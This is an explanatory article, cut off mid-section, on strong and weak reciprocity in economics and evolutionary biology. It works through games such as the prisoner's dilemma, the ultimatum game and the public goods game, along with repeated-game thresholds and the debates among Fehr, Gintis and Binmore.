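# Strong and weak reciprocity: returning favours and harms with and without expected future gain

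## The distinction and the games in which it is stated

Reciprocity means returning kindness with kindness and harm with harm. Economists, game theorists and evolutionary biologists study it because it may help explain how unrelated people manage to trade, work together and keep to rules. People can sometimes expect to gain later from returning a favour, but they often return favours even when they can expect no later gain.

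*Strong Reciprocity, Human Cooperation, and the Enforcement of Social Norms* (Fehr, Fischbacher and Gächter, 2002) gives the example of a taxi passenger in a big city. When he reaches his destination, he pays, even though he could walk away and will never see the driver again. A passenger who takes the same driver to work every morning also pays, but he has an obvious selfish reason, since he will have no ride tomorrow if he cheats today.

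Both passengers hand over the fare, and nobody watching from the pavement could tell their motives apart. The regular customer might be calculating, or he might be just as honest as the stranger, with self-interest happening to point the same way. (The stranger's case isn't perfectly clean either, since the driver might run after him or call the police.)

Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, define a reciprocal person as someone who responds kindly to acts he perceives as kind and with hostility to acts he perceives as hostile. They add that "it is not the expectation of future material benefits that drives reciprocity". Reciprocal behaviour in one-shot interactions, where the parties will not meet again and cannot carry a reputation forward, is "often called" strong reciprocity. Weak reciprocity is "motivated by long-term self-interest in repeated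 interactions". The stranger in the taxi may be showing strong reciprocity, while the regular customer shows weak reciprocity if he pays only to keep his driver.

Fehr and Schmidt report an existing usage ("often called") and credit two earlier works for it. In *Strong Reciprocity and Human Sociality* (2000), the economist Herbert Gintis describes a person who is predisposed to cooperate and to punish non-cooperators even where neither kinship nor reciprocal altruism could justify it. (Reciprocal altruism is the biologist Robert Trivers's term for help that requires a sacrifice now but is repaid later.) Fehr and Fischbacher make nearly the same distinction in *The nature of human altruism* (2003). Strong reciprocators make sacrifices to reward and punish others even if they gain nothing from it, while reciprocal altruists do so only when it serves their long-term interest. Fehr and Schmidt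 also contrast reciprocity with "cooperative" and "retaliatory" behaviour in repeated interactions, though their quotation marks leave some doubt about how strictly those two words apply to only one of the two kinds of behaviour.

Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, calls the regular customer's motive instrumental reciprocity, which means responding to kindness with kindness to keep a profitable relationship going or to earn a profitable reputation. Sobel also points out that one can view essentially all exchanges in natural settings as part of some long-term interaction. If so, everyday life offers very few clear cases of strong reciprocity. This is a large part of why researchers rely on games, in which an experimenter can fix the payoffs and decide whether the players will meet again.

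### The prisoner's dilemma

A game in the technical sense is a description of who can do what, in which order, and what each player ends up with. The predictions below are for a purely self-interested player, who cares only about his own material payoff (usually money in experiments) and plays the game once.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither knows the other's choice when making his own. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, use these payoffs, with A's listed first:

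| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore a dominant strategy, which means it gives a player a better payoff than any alternative, whatever the others do. B faces the same choice, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

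Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only his own strategy. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could raise his payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting.

Only the order of the four payoffs matters for this argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the order as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect against a cooperator, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the "punishment" for mutual defection and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. Despite its name, P has nothing to do with costly punishment, which means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce someone else's.

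In the sequential version, A moves first, and B sees A's move before choosing. David Hume described an example in the eighteenth century. One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow, and both would gain from helping each other. But the farmer who gets help today has no selfish reason to return it tomorrow, so neither helps and both lose their harvests.

Fehr and Fischbacher describe a version with money. A and B each start with 10 units. A can send units to B, then B can send units to A, and the experimenter doubles whatever either sends. If both keep everything, they have 10 each, and if both send everything, they have 20 each. If A sends everything and B keeps everything, A has 0 and B has 30. For all-or-nothing choices, these payoffs are ten times those in the table.

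The standard way to solve a game like this is backward induction, which finds the best choice at the last move, takes that choice as given, and then does the same for the move before it. B moves last. If A has sent his 10 units, B ends with 30 by keeping and 20 by sending. If A has sent nothing, B ends with 10 by keeping and 0 by sending. So B keeps his money either way. A can foresee this, so he knows he will end with 0 by sending and 10 by keeping, and he keeps his money too. The taxi ride has the same structure, since the driver moves first and the passenger decides after the ride whether to pay.

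A's choice depends on what he expects B to do, whereas B has already seen what A did. Suppose A thinks B will match a transfer of 10 with probability p. Sending then gives A an expected 20p, compared with the 10 he gets by keeping his money, so an entirely selfish A will send whenever p is above one half. A first mover's cooperation is therefore weak evidence of strong reciprocity, since he may simply expect to gain from it. That explanation doesn't apply to a second mover who returns a favour in a one-shot game.

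In game theory a payoff measures how desirable an outcome is to the player "for whatever reason", as Turocy and von Stengel put it, while the numbers in an experiment are sums of money. The self-interest prediction treats the two as the same. Suppose a player in the simultaneous game feels bad about defecting on someone who cooperated, and the feeling outweighs a gain of 1 unit of money. He then prefers cooperating and getting 2 to defecting and getting 3. If both players are like this, mutual cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium alongside mutual defection. So a person who cooperates in a one-shot dilemma over money need not be confused or irrational. Fehr and Schmidt likewise keep the assumption that people are rational but drop the assumption that they care only about their own material payoff.

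All of this changes if the same players expect to meet again, because fear of tomorrow's retaliation can then outweigh today's gain from defecting.

### The ultimatum game and the gift-exchange game

The ultimatum game deals with negative reciprocity, or returning harm for harm. A proposer suggests how to divide a fixed sum between himself and a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way. If he refuses, both get nothing.

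By backward induction, a self-interested responder accepts any positive amount, and a self-interested proposer who knows this offers the smallest unit of money and keeps the rest. A responder who rejects an offer of 2 out of 10 gives up 2 in order to take 8 away from the proposer. In a one-shot game, this is costly punishment with no prospect of better offers later.

Nash equilibrium alone does not give this prediction. Suppose a responder plans to reject anything below 5, and a proposer offers exactly 5. Neither can gain by changing only his own plan, so this is also a Nash equilibrium. Backward induction rules out the responder's threat. A self-interested responder who was actually offered 2 would take it, and a proposer who understood this would have no reason to offer 5. A responder who really would reject the 2, out of anger for example, makes a credible threat because he is not purely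 self-interested.

In the ultimatum game, as in the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second mover's choice is more informative about reciprocity, because a generous offer from the first mover may come from either fairness or fear of rejection. Researchers separate these two motives with the dictator game, in which the responder cannot refuse, so a self-interested proposer gives nothing.

The gift-exchange game deals with positive reciprocity, or returning kindness with kindness. It resembles a job whose contract doesn't specify effort. An employer offers a wage, which the worker can accept or reject. If the worker rejects it, both get nothing. If he accepts, he chooses how much effort to make, and more effort earns the employer more money but leaves the worker with less. A self-interested worker picks the lowest effort allowed, whatever the wage, since the wage is already his. The employer,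 anticipating this, offers the lowest wage allowed. A worker who answers a high wage with high effort in a one-shot game gives up money to return a favour.

Fehr and Schmidt point out that the payoff formula affects how risky it is to offer a generous wage. In some versions of the game the employer earns (v − w)e, where v is the value of the worker's output, w is the wage and e is effort on a scale from 0.1 to 1. In another version he earns ve − w. If v = 100, w = 40 and the worker gives full effort, the employer earns 60 under either formula. If the worker gives the minimum, the employer still earns 6 under the first formula but loses 30 under the second. A self-interested worker behaves the same way in both versions, but an employer who is unsure what sort of worker he has hired should be much more cautious under the second. A difference in wages between the two versions therefore need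 not mean that one group of employers was kinder.

In the trust game, an investor sends money to a trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee chooses how much to return. A self-interested trustee returns nothing, so a self-interested investor who expects this sends nothing.

### The public goods game and the option to punish

The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each member has some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all members, including those who put in nothing.

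Suppose four people have 20 units each, and the experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among them. Each unit contributed becomes 1.6 units for the group but returns only 0.4 to the contributor. Each person ends with 32 if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the three get 24 each and the free-rider (someone who benefits from others' contributions without contributing) gets 44. Contributing nothing is the dominant strategy, because each unit contributed leaves the contributor 0.6 worse off whatever the others do. Individual and group interests conflict in this way whenever the multiplier is greater than 1 and smaller than the number of players.

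Since everyone contributes at the same time, nobody can respond to what the others have done. Fehr and Fischbacher therefore look for reciprocity in how members respond to their expectations. A reciprocal member contributes more when he expects the others to contribute more.

Experimenters often add a second stage, in which members learn what the others contributed and can pay to reduce one another's payoffs. In a one-shot game, self-interested players would not punish, because punishing costs money and brings no return. Everyone can foresee this, so adding the second stage does not change what they contribute in the first.

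Fehr and Fischbacher also describe a game in which the punisher is a bystander. An allocator has 100 units and can give any amount to a recipient who has none. A third party with 50 units watches and can then spend units to punish the allocator, who loses 3 units for every unit spent. A self-interested third party never spends anything, and the allocator, knowing this, keeps all 100. Punishment here cannot be revenge for a personal loss, because the allocator has taken nothing from the third party.

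### Proximate and ultimate explanation

The question of why the passenger paid can be about the passenger or about human evolution. Biologists separate the two using a distinction from Ernst Mayr. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* describes ultimate explanations as typically answering why a social behaviour evolved, and proximate explanations as answering how it is produced, for example by motives or by processes in the brain. A proximate explanation might be that the passenger felt he owed the fare. An ultimate explanation would address why people evolved to have such feelings.

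Both explanations can be true. Perhaps a sense of obligation spread because it benefited ancestors who met the same few people repeatedly, but the passenger could still act on it today without expecting anything from the driver. He would count as a strong reciprocator on Fehr and Schmidt's wording, because their definition concerns a person's motives, not why the disposition evolved. "Self-interest" can mean either a motive or a reproductive advantage, and evidence about one doesn't settle the other.

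Researchers have argued over whether advocates of strong reciprocity distinguish proximate from ultimate explanations. Vromen (2017), in *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, describes two camps. West and colleagues accuse the advocates of presenting a proximate mechanism as an ultimate explanation of human cooperation. Laland and colleagues are more sympathetic, and credit the advocates with revising Mayr's distinction so that causes run in both directions between evolution and behaviour. Vromen thinks both camps misrepresent the advocates' position.

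## Weak reciprocity: when returning favours and harms pays later

A taxi customer who pays his regular driver only to be sure of tomorrow's ride is a weak reciprocator. *Reciprocity* (Guala, 2012) points out that models of weak reciprocity require reciprocating to be profitable for the person who does it. Economists can therefore use these models without giving up their usual assumption that people are rational and self-interested.

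Biologists came to the idea from a puzzle about natural selection. An animal that accepts help and gives none should leave more offspring than one that helps, so selection should remove helpers. In 1971 Trivers proposed reciprocal altruism as a solution, because helpers need not leave fewer offspring if their help is repaid. The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton studied this in 1981 using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An animal usually has to recognise its partners to repay them, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Biological Altruism* mention an exception for animals that interact with only one or a few others in their lifetime.

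Axelrod also held tournaments in which computer programs played the repeated dilemma against one another. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Its victory is weaker evidence than it looks. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, argues that Axelrod's limited set of strategies had changed the game, so that pure cooperation was an equilibrium and pure defection wasn't. In Nachbar's simulations of a fixed-length game, partial cooperation could flourish for long periods before defectors exploited it and it died out.

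Trivers offered an ultimate explanation, meaning an account of why reciprocity evolved, so his theory doesn't require anyone to calculate future gains. In a commentary published with Guala's article, the psychologist Pat Barclay imagines two people who help each other out of genuine concern and both end up better off. The derivation below covers the simpler case of players who care only about their own payoffs.

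### How much future is enough

Suppose that after every round the same two people play again with probability δ, the continuation probability. The payoffs are those in the earlier table: T = 3 for defecting against a cooperator, R = 2 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection and S = 0 for cooperating alone.

Player B uses a trigger strategy, which means that he cooperates until A defects and then defects for good. If A always cooperates, he gets R now, R again with probability δ, R a third time with probability δ², and so on. This adds up to R/(1 − δ). If A defects now, he gets T once and can do no better than P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

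R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and therefore

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5. A's expected totals on either side of it are:

| Continuation probability | A always cooperates | A defects from now on |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.6 | 2/0.4 = 5 | 3 + 0.6/0.4 = 4.5 |
| δ = 0.4 | 2/0.6 ≈ 3.33 | 3 + 0.4/0.6 ≈ 3.67 |

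If A defects, he gains one extra unit in that round and loses one unit in each later round. He can expect 1.5 later rounds when δ is 0.6, but only about 0.67 when δ is 0.4. He gains nothing by planning to defect later instead of now, because he can expect the same number of later rounds from every round he reaches. The condition does not include S because the player who defects first never receives it.

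Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, give the same threshold and credit the use of trigger strategies to a 1971 paper by Friedman. Biologists often write the condition in terms of costs and benefits. In Nowak (2006), *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, a cooperator bears a cost c to give someone else a benefit b. Then T = b, R = b − c and P = 0, so the threshold becomes c/b. If a favour costs the giver 1 and is worth 4 to the recipient, a one-in-four chance of another round is enough.

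Impatience has the same effect as a shorter game. Someone who has a 0.6 chance of reaching the next round, and who values a unit in that round at 0.8 of a unit today, should replace δ with 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. That is just below the threshold of 0.5, so he defects.

### Why retaliation can be self-interested

Suppose B has just defected and A expects him to keep doing so. A gets 0 per round if he goes on cooperating and 1 if he defects too, so he would stop cooperating even if he felt no anger and didn't care what happened to B. This cuts B's payoff from 3 to 1 per round, which gives B a reason not to defect if he foresees it. Guala describes such withdrawal as self-defence, since it harms the free-rider but benefits the person who withdraws. A responder who rejects a low offer in a one-shot ultimatum game, by contrast, leaves himself poorer.

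This holds only if A has reason to expect more defection. Suppose instead that both use tit-for-tat and B defects once by mistake. If A retaliates, he gets 3 in the next round, then 0 when B copies him, then 3 again, and so on. If he lets the mistake pass, both go back to getting 2 in every round. At δ = 0.6, retaliating is worth about 4.7 to A and forgiving is worth 5. If A were self-interested and knew that B was using tit-for-tat, he would forgive.

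### Where the explanation runs out

Critics accept this arithmetic but argue that the conditions are too demanding for weak reciprocity to explain much of human cooperation. The conditions Guala lists are a long enough future, a small number of players, and information that circulates freely and without error. Even when they all hold, the players still have too many equilibria to choose from.

The time horizon is the simplest of these limits. A customer has little to fear from his driver if he is about to move to another city or hardly cares about next week.

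Poor information weakens the threat of retaliation in a similar way. In the example with δ = 0.6, always cooperating was worth 5 to A and defecting was worth 4.5. But if B notices only half of A's defections, A can expect about 5.4 from defecting in every round, which is more than A gets from cooperating.

A larger group raises the threshold only a little if everyone can see what everyone else does and nobody makes mistakes. In the earlier public goods game with four people, T is 44, R is 32 and P is 20, so the threshold is (44 − 32)/(44 − 20), which is again 0.5. With a hundred members and the same multiplier, it rises to about 0.62.

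But people sometimes fail to contribute by accident, and in a public goods game without a punishment stage, members can retaliate only by withholding their own contributions, which hurts the other contributors as well as the free-rider. If each member accidentally fails to contribute in 1% of rounds, all four members of the small group contribute in 96% of rounds, but all hundred members of the large group do so in only 37%. A trigger strategy that responds to any failure would soon end cooperation in the large group. A more tolerant rule, such as contributing as long as most others do, survives accidents but lets a few people free-ride indefinitely.

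Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, in *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups* (1988), examined how rules of this kind fare under natural selection when groups form at random. They found that the conditions for reciprocity to evolve become extremely restrictive as groups grow. One reason is that while reciprocators are still rare, a large group is unlikely to consist entirely of them. If one individual in ten is a reciprocator, a reciprocator with a single partner has a one-in-ten chance of being paired with another, but in a group of ten, the chance that all nine others are reciprocators is one in a billion.

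Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, points out that standard results for "patient" players usually hold the number of players fixed while δ approaches 1. In a large society, patience matters relative to the size of the population. It is also hard to believe that everyone in such a society sees the same information, or that everyone behaves rationally.

The problem of too many equilibria comes from the folk theorem, a result that game theorists knew informally before anyone published it. According to the theorem, if δ is high enough, players in an indefinitely repeated game can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on him. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that lowest payoff is 1, because a player who always defects never gets less. Guala gives the example of two people who agree that one will cooperate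 on Monday, Wednesday and Friday and the other on the remaining four days. The first averages about 1.7 and the second about 1.3. Both average more than 1, so neither wants to break the arrangement, even if it is unfair. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

The folk theorem therefore shows that selfish people can cooperate, but gives no reason to expect that they will. In *Social norms or social preferences?* (Binmore, 2010), the economist Ken Binmore says he thinks social norms fill this gap by helping people settle on one equilibrium among many. Gintis had earlier objected in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* that the theorem's equilibria lack dynamic stability when there are several players, which means roughly that a population pushed slightly away from one need not return to it.

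### Binmore's reply

Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, defends weak reciprocity against Gintis and the economist Paul Seabright, who had criticised his book *Natural Justice*. Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, had argued that Binmore had to assume that hunter-gatherers monitored one another very reliably. Gintis had objected that monitoring and punishing others is a burden. Binmore replies that monitoring is almost no burden in a close-knit community, because people watch those they deal with every day anyway. He reports that when he lived in a small village, his neighbours enjoyed keeping track of him. He adds that people who don't help punish offenders risk disapproval themselves.

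One of Binmore's examples suggests a bolder answer, that the limits of the theory are also the limits of spontaneous cooperation. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger ran a public goods game among the Orma, an East African people, they contributed generously. Her assistants immediately recognised the game as *harambee*, the local practice of collecting contributions for projects such as a school. Villagers strictly enforce these contributions among themselves, but national and cross-regional collections are corrupt, as Binmore would expect where people can't monitor one another. If cooperation really does fail where the conditions for weak reciprocity fail, the theory's narrowness counts in its favour.

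Other evidence fits this reply. Wolitzky discusses work by Miguel and Gugerty on rural western Kenya, where more ethnically diverse areas had worse-funded schools and worse-maintained wells. School committees in these areas also put less pressure on parents who hadn't paid. Miguel and Gugerty argue that this is because people can sanction members of their own ethnic group more easily than outsiders, though they assume this difference in their formal model and don't derive it.

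Guala describes villages in the Italian Alps that adopted written charters to protect their common pastures between 1200 and 1800. The charters banned the sale of grazing rights, so families passed them on and had a stake in the distant future. They also required regular meetings, where information could spread. Small and remote villages, where people presumably already knew each other's business, were less likely to adopt a charter. The villages that did adopt one seem to have deliberately created the long time horizon and good information that weak reciprocity requires.

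The reply is less convincing for a taxi passenger in a large city who pays a driver he will never see again. Binmore can say that the passenger is following a habit he learned in repeated dealings, but Binmore would then be conceding that the passenger isn't calculating his gains from this ride.

### When everyone knows the last round

Selfish players lose the long-term reason to cooperate when they know in advance which round is the last. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, two selfish players both defect in round ten. Since nothing they do in round nine can change that, they defect in round nine as well, and by the same reasoning in every round back to the first. Yet people in experiments often cooperate for much of such a game.

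The argument depends on both players knowing exactly when the game ends and knowing that they both know it. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a very small departure from this shared knowledge makes cooperation possible.

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) instead drops the assumption that B knows A is selfish. B now thinks there is a small chance that A always plays tit-for-tat. A selfish A therefore imitates tit-for-tat until near the end of the game, which gives B reason to keep cooperating. If A failed to return B's cooperation even once, he would reveal that he is selfish, and both would defect from then on.

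Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any defection stays below a fixed limit, however long the game is. Suppose each player gets 1 when both cooperate and 0 when both defect, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and a lone cooperator loses 1. If B thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that A plays tit-for-tat, Kreps and colleagues' formula confines defection to the last 73 rounds at most, leaving aside equilibria that are worse for the players than some other equilibrium. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the first 927 would be entirely cooperative. They note that their limits are loose, so defection may well begin later.

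A player who always follows tit-for-tat is not quite a strong reciprocator as Fehr and Schmidt define one, because he follows a rule and may have no feelings about kindness. In a second model, Kreps and colleagues suppose instead that each player might enjoy cooperating with someone who cooperates. Long cooperation is again possible, but only if each player is uncertain about the other, and it is only one of several equilibria.

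A two-round example with sequential moves shows how a selfish player might reason. The payoffs are T = 7, R = 5, P = 2 and S = 0, and A moves first in both rounds. A has cooperated in round one, and B, who is selfish, must decide whether to do the same. He thinks there is a probability p that A is a strong reciprocator, who will cooperate in round two only if B cooperates now. If A is selfish, A will defect in round two whatever B does. B will defect in round two because it is the last round.

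If B defects now, he gets 7, and then 2 when A defects in round two, for a total of 9. If he cooperates now, he gets 5, and then either 7 from a reciprocal A or 2 from a selfish one. His expected total is 5 + 7p + 2(1 − p) = 7 + 5p. Cooperating is at least as good when 7 + 5p ≥ 9, or

p ≥ (7 − 5)/(7 − 2) = 0.4.

The formula is the same as the one for δ, with p, the chance that the partner is reciprocal, in place of the chance of another round. B should base p on what he has just seen. Suppose a quarter of first movers are reciprocal and all of them cooperate in round one, while half of the selfish ones do. Then 0.25/0.625 = 0.4 of the first movers who cooperated are reciprocal, which is just enough for B.

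B's cooperation in round one is weak reciprocity, because he cooperates for the 7 he hopes to collect. But he can hope for the 7 only because he thinks A may return a favour in the last round, when it no longer pays. If B were sure that everyone was selfish, he would defect at once. Reuben and Suetens call B's strategy reputation building, and designed their experiment partly to measure how common it is. Andreoni and Miller had earlier tested the model of Kreps and colleagues directly, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, and found that it predicted behaviour well.

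A few reciprocators can be enough to support a lot of cooperation among selfish players. Binmore describes a small labour market in which 8 employers and 9 workers are matched anonymously in each period. If the wage is low, employer and worker get 0.1 each. If it is high, they get 0.9 each when the worker makes an effort, but a worker who shirks gets 1 and leaves the employer with 0. If one player in eight automatically reciprocates until he sees someone deviate, there is an equilibrium in which everyone acts generously until the final period. Even in that period, a selfish employer who offers a high wage can expect 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.1125, slightly more than the 0.1 from a low wage.

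Binmore uses this model to argue against Fehr and his colleagues. An observer who saw all that generosity might wrongly conclude that most people like to reciprocate. He thinks his one in eight need not have an inborn taste for reciprocating either, and suggests that they are more heavily conditioned to follow everyday norms. Still, his selfish players cooperate because they believe some others will reciprocate without calculating.

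Weak reciprocity doesn't always depend on such a belief. In an indefinitely repeated game with δ above the threshold, two players can cooperate even if each knows the other is entirely selfish. The belief also doesn't have to be true. In one variant of the model by Kreps and colleagues, A is selfish and B knows it, but A isn't sure that B knows. A imitates tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive B, and B pretends to be deceived because he profits too.

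### Reputation with third parties

In indirect reciprocity, someone other than the person who was helped or harmed responds. A helps B, C hears about it, and C is then more willing to help A. If A helped B to earn C's good opinion, his motive was future gain, so he is a weak reciprocator even if he never sees B again. Biologists' simple condition for this case is that the probability of knowing someone's reputation must exceed c/b.

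Online marketplaces rely on this mechanism. A buyer and seller on eBay may trade only once, but a seller who cheats can get a bad rating that drives away other buyers. Those buyers don't need to feel indignant on the victim's behalf, because avoiding a dishonest seller protects their own money.

Wolitzky explains that the quality of the information matters a great deal. A cheat can often rejoin a site under a new name, so newcomers may have to accept poor terms until they have proved themselves. Ratings can also be dishonest. When eBay let both sides rate each other, sellers often retaliated against bad ratings with their own, which gave cheated buyers a reason to keep quiet. In 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers give buyers bad ratings. Outside such markets, an observer may need to know why someone refused to help, because otherwise a person who turns away a known cheat may get a bad reputation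 himself.

An eBay sale is therefore not a one-shot interaction in the sense relevant to strong reciprocity, even if the two traders never deal with each other again.

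## Strong reciprocity: returning favours and harms without expected gain

Bowles and Gintis used the term "strong reciprocity" in *The Evolution of Strong Reciprocity* (1998), two years before the first of the papers that Fehr and Schmidt credit for it. They describe people who obey a social norm and punish those who break it, even when self-regarding preferences cannot explain this behaviour. Their broad category of weak reciprocity covers reciprocal altruism, tit-for-tat and exchange under complete contracts, so a buyer who pays only because a court would make him pay is a weak reciprocator.

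### What the definitions require

Gintis's definition in *Strong Reciprocity and Human Sociality* kept the reference to cooperation but left out norms. Fehr, Fischbacher and Gächter then replaced cooperation with kindness in their definition. Their strong reciprocator gives up resources to be kind to people who are being kind (strong positive reciprocity) and to punish those who are being unkind (strong negative reciprocity). A year later, Fehr and Fischbacher restored norms to the definition.

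| Definition | Helpful side | Punishing side | Mentions norms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowles and Gintis, 1998 | Obeys a norm | Punishes people who break it | Yes |
| Gintis, 2000 | Cooperates | Punishes non-cooperators | No |
| Fehr, Fischbacher and Gächter, 2002 | Rewards kindness | Punishes unkindness | No |
| Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003 | Rewards cooperative, norm-abiding behaviour | Punishes norm violations | Yes |

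All four definitions require punishment, but only the last two strictly require rewarding. Someone who cooperates with everybody until he meets a defector, and then pays to punish the defector, meets Gintis's definition without rewarding anyone. A person who returns every favour but would never spend money on punishment fails all four, which makes the term awkward if rewarders and punishers turn out to be different people. Fehr and Schmidt avoid this problem by applying the term to reciprocal behaviour in one-shot interactions, so a single returned favour is enough.

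The mention of norms matters most for bystanders. In the third-party game described earlier, an allocator who keeps too much breaks a norm of sharing, so Fehr and Fischbacher's definition clearly covers a bystander who pays to punish the allocator. It's less clear that the bystander is returning harm for harm, since nobody has harmed him. A definition based on kindness covers the bystander only if it counts unkindness to someone else.

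Later authors don't all use the term the same way. Paál (2021), in an encyclopedia entry titled *Strong Reciprocity*, includes both rewards for cooperation and sanctions for norm violators. But *The Effects of Extra-Somatic Weapons on the Evolution of Human Cooperation* defines strong reciprocity as a propensity to cooperate unconditionally, even at a cost and with no reward now or later. Fehr, Fischbacher and Gächter would call that altruism, and use a simple game to show how it differs from strong reciprocity.

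### One game, several motives

The game is a one-shot sequential prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs below. A moves first, and his payoff is listed first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| **A defects** | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

B gives up 2 by cooperating and A gains 5, whatever A has done. If A cooperated, B's cooperation lowers B's payoff from 7 to 5 and raises A's from 0 to 5. If A defected, it lowers B's payoff from 2 to 0 and raises A's from 2 to 7.

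Fehr, Fischbacher and Gächter define an altruist as unconditionally kind, so an altruist cooperates whether A cooperated or defected. A strong reciprocator cooperates if A cooperated and defects if A defected. A reciprocal altruist defects either way, as a selfish player would, because the game has no later round.

Fehr and Schmidt define altruism more broadly, as always placing a positive value on what others receive. Suppose B values each unit of A's money *a* times as much as a unit of his own. He cooperates if 5*a* ≥ 2, or *a* ≥ 0.4. A mild altruist with *a* = 0.3 therefore defects whether A cooperated or defected, and one with *a* = 0.5 cooperates either way. An altruist who cares more about poorer people might respond to A's choice, because without B's help A has 0 after cooperating and 2 after defecting. If *a* is negative, B is spiteful and always defects.

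A strong reciprocator in B's position returns cooperation, which a selfish or spiteful player wouldn't do, and answers defection with defection, which an unconditional altruist wouldn't do. But B earns money by answering defection with defection, so this isn't costly punishment. The game can therefore show whether someone is willing to pay to return a favour, but not a harm.

The ultimatum game can show people returning harms without expected gain, though spite can lead to the same choices. A spiteful responder who puts a weight of −0.3 on the proposer's money will refuse 2 out of 10, because 2 − 0.3 × 8 is below zero, but accept an even split, because 5 − 0.3 × 5 is above zero. From these two choices, he looks like someone who only punishes unfairness. The prisoner's dilemma can distinguish him from a reciprocator, because he would defect even in reply to cooperation. Fehr and Fischbacher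 (2002), in *Why Social Preferences Matter*, argue along these lines that neither altruism nor spite can explain why the same people help others at a cost in one situation and harm others in another.

### Inequity aversion

Inequity aversion is harder to rule out. Fehr and Schmidt proposed a formula for it in 1999. If B receives x_B and A receives x_A, B's utility is

U_B = x_B − α · max(x_A − x_B, 0) − β · max(x_B − x_A, 0).

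The number α measures how much B dislikes having less than A, and β how much he dislikes having more. Only one penalty can apply at a time, and neither applies when the payoffs are equal. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, because people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. They also assume that β lies between 0 and 1. A person with β above 1 would throw away money just to reduce his lead.

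If A has cooperated, B gets 5 by cooperating, with no penalty. By defecting he gets 7, but he is then 7 ahead of A, so his utility is 7 − 7β. He cooperates if

5 ≥ 7 − 7β, or β ≥ 2/7 ≈ 0.29.

If A has defected, B gets 2 by defecting, again with no penalty. If he cooperated, he would get 0 and A would get 7, giving him a utility of −7α. That is at most 0, which is less than 2, so he defects whatever his α and β are.

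So a person with β of at least 2/7 repays cooperation and answers defection with defection. He makes the same choices as a strong reciprocator, but he doesn't care what A intended or whether A was kind. He may also punish as a strong reciprocator would. If he is offered 2 out of 10 in the ultimatum game, accepting is worth 2 − 6α to him and refusing is worth 0, so he refuses whenever α is above 1/3. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, he would act like a strong reciprocator in both games.

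Economists sometimes use models of inequity aversion in place of models of reciprocity because they are much easier to work with. *Why Social Preferences Matter* recommends them as a convenient way to "mimic" reciprocal behaviour, but Fehr and Fischbacher also say there that the evidence points to reciprocity as the stronger motive.

One way to distinguish reciprocity from inequity aversion is to have a computer pick the offer in an ultimatum game. The responder faces the same two sums of money, but the proposer has done nothing kind or unkind. An inequity-averse responder should refuse just as often as when a person picks the offer. Bowles and Gintis cite a 1995 study by Blount in which people were significantly less likely to reject a computer's offers than another person's.

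They also cite work by Abbink and colleagues, who changed the game so that a rejection no longer hurt the proposer. Responders then rejected far fewer offers. This is evidence against the idea that people can't bring themselves to accept an insulting sum, but it doesn't separate revenge from a dislike of inequality, because a responder who refuses while the proposer keeps his share only falls further behind.

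Another test leaves the decision with the proposer but changes what else he could have offered. An offer of 2 out of 10 seems greedy if he could have offered 5, but fairly generous if his only other choice was to offer nothing. The formula above doesn't capture this difference, because accepting is worth 2 − 6α in both cases. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) ran such a test and found that responders rejected identical offers at systematically different rates, depending on the proposer's other options. They concluded that models based only on the distribution of payoffs cannot "fully" capture negative reciprocity. The word "fully" is a fair qualification, since some people who reject a low offer may well dislike the inequality too.

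### Intentions and types

Most models in which people respond to kindness measure A's kindness to B by comparing what A gave B with what A could have given. They also account for what A expected B to do next, because the same action can reflect different intentions.

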